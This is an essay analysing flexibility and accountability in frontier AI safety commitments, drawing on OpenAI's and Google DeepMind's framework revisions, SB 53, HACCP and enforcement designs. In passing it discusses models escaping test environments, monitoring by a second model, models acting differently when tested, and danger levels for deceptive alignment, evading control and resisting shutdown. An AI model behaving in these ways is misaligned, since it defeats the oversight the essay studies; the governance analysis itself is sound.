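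Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure, but AI developers have nothing like the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer. Such an insurer probably couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but it could cover smaller losses, such as those of a company hacked by an escaped agent. If it received every auditor's report and charged careless members more, a bad audit would cost a developer money even if the public never saw it. The six signatories could set up the insurer without waiting for Congress.

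## Flexibility, and whether it must cost accountability

A company can be free to choose its methods without being free to abandon its obligations, but defenders of voluntary commitments tend to praise flexibility without separating the two. The owner of a nuclear plant can choose how to train its operators but must answer to inspectors while the reactor is running. A company that signed the White House accord can choose how to monitor its models, and it can also leave the accord.

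### Five freedoms and one safety measure

A company may have a say over a safety measure's goal, the means of reaching it, its timing, later revisions, and whether to keep it at all. A hypothetical rule requires that from 1 March a developer's safeguards stop at least 95 of every 100 attempts by a model to escape its test environment. An inspector checks this by staging 100 attempts and counting how many the safeguards stop.

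| Freedom | What the company may decide | What the inspector can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Whether to cut off the internet, have a second model watch the first, or make staff approve each action | Whether the safeguards stop 95 attempts |
| Timing | Whether to comply in March or next year | Whether the company met its own date, if it named one |
| Revision | Whether to change 95 to 80 later | Whether it met the figure in force that day, if old versions stay public |
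| Goal | Whether to aim for 95, 60 or "appropriate" safeguards | Whether it reached its own figure, but not whether the figure is good enough |
| Exit | Whether to have the measure at all | Nothing, once the company has left |

A developer's choice of safeguards hardly affects the inspector's job. The inspector counts the results the same way for every developer and does not have to decide which safeguards are better.

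Letting a company choose the timing does little harm if it has to name a date and can't choose which result to submit. Safeguards that really stop only 90% of attempts would pass a single inspection by luck about 6% of the time. If the company could repeat the inspection ten times and submit the best result, its chance of passing would be about 45%.

Letting a company choose its own goal does more damage to accountability, because a company that aims to stop 60 out of 100 attempts can pass every inspection while 40 succeed. If its goal is "appropriate" safeguards, the inspector has no figure to compare the result with. A company that can revise its goal without notice can pass by lowering the figure the day before the inspection, and one that can withdraw from the commitment doesn't need to change the figure at all.

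Abandoning a voluntary commitment isn't always bad. Wildeford complains that companies can withdraw from promises whenever they like with few immediate consequences, but concedes that Google may have been right to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. If so, the flexibility was useful. But the same freedom lets a company correct a mistake or escape a burdensome commitment, and outsiders often can't tell which it is doing.

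The example is easier to check than much of AI safety because the inspector can count something. But even this count might be misleading, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### The argument for a trade-off

The case that flexibility has to cost accountability rests on four premises:

1. AI changes faster than governments can change rules.
2. Fixed rules therefore misfire, by banning harmless things or missing dangerous ones.
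3. Companies therefore need discretion.
4. Discretion leaves outsiders with nothing firm to judge.

If all four hold, a government has to choose between rules that don't fit and companies that nobody can judge.

AI changes faster than most legislation. A Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed. But companies' own rules go out of date too. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was working on a new version. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity,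 and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI could revise its rules without anyone else's vote, but it apparently didn't finish the new version before Astra reached Critical.

Governments can revise their rules too. New York amended its frontier AI law before it took effect. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with governments adopting agreed safeguards now and strengthening them later. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI moves too fast for law.

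Whether a fixed rule fails depends on what it specifies. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to repeat its danger tests whenever a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms, more than doubled. By 2025 OpenAI could give models new abilities through better reasoning, without as much extra training, so the doubling rule had become a poor guide to when a model needed testing. OpenAI had also promised to test after major algorithmic breakthroughs, which would have covered some of these cases, but a legislature that had copied only the doubling rule into a statute would have been left with an unreliable trigger for testing.

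A rule about results usually lasts longer than a rule about methods. A ban on letting AI models break into other people's computers would make as much sense in 2036 as it does now, whatever the models look like. But governments can also set goals badly. Wildeford suggests that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, and that very high standards are delaying them. If so, the standard may be too strict, and giving manufacturers more freedom in how they meet it wouldn't help.

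So companies do need discretion, mostly over how they meet a goal and sometimes over when. But this does not justify letting them choose the goal or abandon it when they like. Regulators in other industries have for decades given companies this discretion without letting them do either.

### Rules that make companies plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a government can intervene. It can prescribe what a company does, for instance by requiring a particular filter. It can prescribe results, for instance by limiting chimney emissions. Or it can intervene at the planning stage and require the company to study its own risks, write rules to control them and follow those rules. The paper calls this last approach management-based regulation.

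Their main example is food. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", but nobody can see or smell most dangerous microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A sausage maker might apply it like this:

1. It draws a flow chart of production and lists what could go wrong at each stage, such as bacteria surviving in undercooked meat.
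2. It identifies the points where it can control each hazard. For undercooking, that is the oven.
3. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the sausage.
4. It decides how often staff will check the temperature, and what they will do with a batch that falls short.
5. It keeps records and checks whether the plan works.

The department doesn't have to approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements. A company breaks the rules if its plan doesn't meet the department's requirements or if it ships contaminated food. The sausage maker can therefore choose its oven, its procedures and, within reason, its temperature limit, but its sausages must be safe to eat.

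Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works relatively well when companies differ a lot and regulators find it hard to measure results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Companies know more about their own risks than officials do, may comply more willingly with rules they wrote, and can experiment. The main drawback is that it is unclear what counts as good management, so regulators have to be involved at several stages instead of checking one number at the end.

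Some evidence suggests that planning rules change what companies do. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than similar factories elsewhere, although the advantage seems to have faded after about six years. This is a better result than chemical companies got from Responsible Care, which also relied on management practices but was not required by law.

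California's SB 53 is management-based regulation for AI. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom's experts wrote after he vetoed SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues present the approach as a way to combine flexibility with independent accountability. They also see it as a way out of the evidence dilemma, since lawmakers should learn from the disclosures what to require next.

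The comparison with meat plants shows how much of the checking California has left out.

| | Meat plants under HACCP | Frontier developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The company | The company |
| What officials can read | The whole plan and its records | The published version and regular summaries, or more if the attorney general investigates |
| Can officials take their own measurements? | Yes | No right to test a model |
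| Forbidden result | Shipping contaminated food | None |

California has gone further in trusting developers than in verifying what they do. Ziosi and colleagues partly accept this, and in their view officials still have to decide how much detail a framework must contain. They also think SB 53 needs to address AI that fully automates AI research, which could make a company's plan out of date within weeks.

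A rule that forbids a result still has to be enforced. The 1996 meat rules limited salmonella in samples. When a Texas beef processor repeatedly failed those tests, the US Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department lacked the authority, partly because the salmonella might have arrived with the raw meat. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a customer had modified its model before the model caused harm.

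So companies can choose their own means and still leave outsiders plenty to judge, as long as outsiders can inspect the work and someone else has set a minimum standard. The fourth premise holds when companies are free to set their own goals or to withdraw from their commitments. When they are free to revise those commitments, whether it holds depends on how they use that freedom.

### What OpenAI changed in its own rules

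OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The newer version includes a log of 12 key changes. One way to judge them is to ask what each did to OpenAI's duties:

- A change tightens a duty if OpenAI must now do something it didn't have to do before, or do it to a stricter standard.
- A change loosens a duty if OpenAI may now do something it had ruled out, or skip something it had promised.
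- A change clarifies if it only explains or reorganises. An entry that explains one thing and changes another counts as a change.

A company can leave changes out of its own log, so the table's last column adds those the log doesn't mention. The column covers only duties about who checks OpenAI's work and when.

| Effect | In OpenAI's log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 3: research on five less understood risks; specific safeguards for each danger; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | 4: publishing test results for major releases; outside security audits for high-risk models; a yearly review of the framework; investigating staff reports of violations |
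| Loosened | 4: no more "medium" limit for release; fewer tracked risks; fewer safety drills; permission to relax safeguards if a rival does | 7: no fixed trigger for repeating tests; no general promise of independent audits of the tests; no general promise of outside access for new releases; no monthly risk report; no automatic documents for the board; no consulting the board on who joins the safety advisory group; no duty to present evidence for and against each change to the framework |
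| Clarified | 4: how risks and safeguards relate; criteria for tracking a risk; how to draw out a model's full abilities; who decides what | Not counted |
| Unclear | 1: a new way of judging whether safeguards work | Not counted |

OpenAI therefore loosened 11 duties and tightened 7. The totals are a weak measure by themselves, because a cancelled drill counts as much as a new set of safeguards against misaligned models. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, the criteria for tracking a risk count as a clarification here, but OpenAI used them to stop tracking persuasion.

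Some of the changes were improvements. In 2023 OpenAI planned to judge its safeguards by running the same danger tests on the protected model. A model that refuses dangerous requests would score low on these tests, and so look safe, even if a determined user could get round the refusals, so OpenAI was right to call this method flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted soon after the change, found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary said the framework wasn't "much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

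The same problem affects the best-known change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with appropriate protections. This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. Under the 2023 text, a dangerous model could also have passed if its protected version scored "medium". Under the 2025 text, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. Outsiders could have compared a score with a limit, but they would find it much harder to dispute a judgement about sufficiency.

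Most of the lost checks had let someone other than OpenAI's managers see the work. None of the seven appears in the log, so a reader would have had to compare the two documents to find them. In 2023 any team that wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence on both sides. OpenAI was free to drop that requirement and did so in 2025, which made later revisions easier.

### Astra and the word "many"

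The count leaves out changes to the danger levels, some of which made them stricter and others looser. One important change concerned cybersecurity. In the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier for a model to reach and therefore stricter for the company. OpenAI's description of Astra in September 2026 matches the newer wording, with flaws found across many well-protected systems. Under the old wording Astra might have avoided the Critical label, unless it met an alternative test in both versions about new strategies of attack. In this case, OpenAI's freedom to revise its commitments gave the public a better rule.

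It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, while the largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold. On 1 September, after delaying parts of Astra's development and release, the company confirmed that the model was Critical. It released Astra that month.

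OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt began only when it was sure about Astra, and that by then it had the safeguards. A critic can reply that slowing some of the work is not halting it, and that a company shouldn't be able to postpone a duty by staying unsure. The pauses were real and probably expensive, so OpenAI didn't ignore its rules. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it, decided when it applied and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. An inspector with access to the training records could say when work on Astra stopped and restarted, but couldn't settle whether that satisfied the framework.

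OpenAI's 2023 framework gave most of the work of applying its rules to a dedicated Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. The 2025 framework gives that team no specific job, so OpenAI could have closed it without breaking the framework.

Binding law has added another kind of flexibility by letting developers choose which document it applies to. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, it wrote that its Preparedness Framework still contained internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). If only the newer document is legally binding, OpenAI can drop those extra practices without giving the notice and reasons that SB 53 requires. A company has a sensible reason to keep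 the two documents separate, since it could otherwise be fined for breaking promises that exceed the law, but the separation leaves those promises with the weakest protection.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework more often, but so far with less sign of retreat. It lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The third added harmful manipulation and models that resist being shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025).

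For the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, lists six changes. By the rule used for OpenAI, three tightened duties and three clarified them:

| Change in version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|
| A new, lower type of danger level, for "significant" rather than "severe" harm | Tightened |
| Two levels of this type, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for models that might evade human control | Tightened |
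| Stronger security against disloyal staff and well-funded criminals | Tightened |
| Misalignment and AI research merged into one category of risk | Clarified |
| A five-step process for managing risk | Clarified |
| A short governance section and a glossary | Clarified |

DeepMind's record looks much better than OpenAI's, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The GovAI list describes what was new in the document, so it can easily miss what was removed. Most of OpenAI's loosening was visible only by checking which duties in the old text had no equivalent in the new one. DeepMind's framework also had fewer outside checks to lose. The commentary points out that Google may involve outsiders "as needed", with no indication of when that is, and that the governance section doesn't identify who can block a release.

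With its new level for evading control, Google has accepted a stricter duty, but an outsider would struggle to show that Google had broken it. A model reaches the level when significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out", and the commentary finds no indication of which tests would decide this.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved in opposite directions on the same risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger in April 2025, arguing that persuasion needed solutions across society and didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the old Critical level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list, though both companies had access to much the same research.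 Either decision may be reasonable, but the public got different levels of protection from the same danger, and no one outside the companies had a say.

### Where the instruments stand

The table compares the main instruments on flexibility and accountability. A company has high flexibility if it makes the final decision on its safety goals or can leave the arrangement. Accountability is stronger if a public authority can demand evidence and penalise a breach.

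| | Weaker accountability | Stronger accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher flexibility** | White House commitments of 2023; Seoul commitments; early access scheme of June 2026; White House accord; safety frameworks that no law covers | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; the Illinois law |
| **Lower flexibility** | The TikTok ban while the president refused to enforce it | The EU AI Act, with or without its Code of Practice; HACCP for meat plants; the EU's limits on car emissions |

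A rule can provide both flexibility and accountability (top right) or neither (bottom left). Under the three state laws, a company can write its own goals and still answer to a prosecutor. With the TikTok ban, the government gave up flexibility without gaining accountability. No frontier AI rule clearly belongs in the same group as the ban yet, although one would if officials announced that they wouldn't enforce it.

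However, the two groups on the right provide different kinds of accountability. California can check whether a developer followed its plan, while the European Commission can also judge whether the plan was good enough, as meat inspectors can. All of these rules, including the European ones, leave companies considerable freedom over means. The extra freedom under the state laws is mostly freedom to choose the goal, so nobody can penalise a company for aiming too low.

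### Designs that try to provide both

One option is to make disclosure compulsory but let developers choose their own safeguards. In the example of the test environment, a law could require every developer to publish the share of staged escape attempts that its safeguards stop, measured the same way. The law would set no minimum, so the legislature wouldn't have to guess the right one, but a company that stopped 60 attempts would have to explain why it did worse than a rival that stopped 95. Coglianese and Lazer regard disclosure rules as a simple form of management-based regulation when the rules are meant to make managers pay attention to a problem.

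The main weakness of publishing the number is that it works only if somebody reacts to it. Most of the risk from an escaped model falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, so the developer may lose few sales over a bad figure. Publication also gives the company a reason to improve its score instead of its safety, as carmakers did with the official emissions test. An inspector who kept changing the staged attempts would make it harder to raise the score without improving safety.

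Another option is to require notice and reasons for every revision. SB 53 requires both for important changes, but lets a company publish them up to 30 days after making the change. A stricter version would let a company tighten its framework at once but make it wait, say, 60 days before loosening it. The company would also have to list every duty it was removing, with the evidence for and against each removal. This would have made OpenAI's seven missing entries public before the changes took effect.

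A law that requires reasons doesn't require good ones, though, so a company can write "to reflect current best practice" beside any deletion. Worse, the waiting period encourages companies to promise less. A company that isn't sure it can keep stopping 95 attempts will promise to stop 80, because it could no longer lower the number quickly. An exception for emergencies would help with genuine mistakes, but companies would probably overuse it.

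Penalties can also start low and rise. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the bottom, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or withdraws the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators can start gently because companies know that severe penalties are available.

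They pair this with "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the regulator approves and enforces them. A developer could then propose its own figure for escape attempts, and the regulator could reject 60 as too low. The EU comes closest to this in AI, with steps that range from friendly dialogues to the recall of a model. New York has only two steps, and even the higher fine is small for the companies it covers.

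A pyramid of escalating penalties works best when the regulator and the company meet many times and no single breach is disastrous. A developer that expects only a warning for its first breach has little reason to avoid it, and in a race, skipping one test may be enough to get ahead. For the most dangerous models, the regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid. Developers must also believe the regulator would impose the harshest penalties, and they may not believe a threat to withdraw a widely used model.

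Under the last design, a voluntary promise becomes law on a set date. A legislature could accept the accord's audits as a voluntary measure until January 2028, and provide in the same statute that they become compulsory on that date unless it votes otherwise. Companies would have time to find out which kinds of audit work, and the rule would take effect even if the legislature were deadlocked. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation arrived, but there was no deadline for that regulation. European carmakers might also have taken their 140-gram promise more seriously if missing it had triggered automatic fines instead of a new round of legislation.

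But a legislature has to pass the statute first, so this design reduces the political difficulty of passing a law without removing it. Lawmakers can also postpone the date. A 1997 American law set a formula that later required automatic cuts in doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Congress postponed the cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. The EU has already delayed part of its AI Act.

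Companies would also be more careful about what they promised if they knew it would later bind them. Google dropped its fact-checking commitments shortly before the EU's disinformation code gained legal force, and an AI developer could do the same in the month before an expiry date. To prevent this, the legislature would have to write the text of the promise into the statute as soon as it accepted the promise, and the company would lose its freedom to revise the goal years before the duty became binding.
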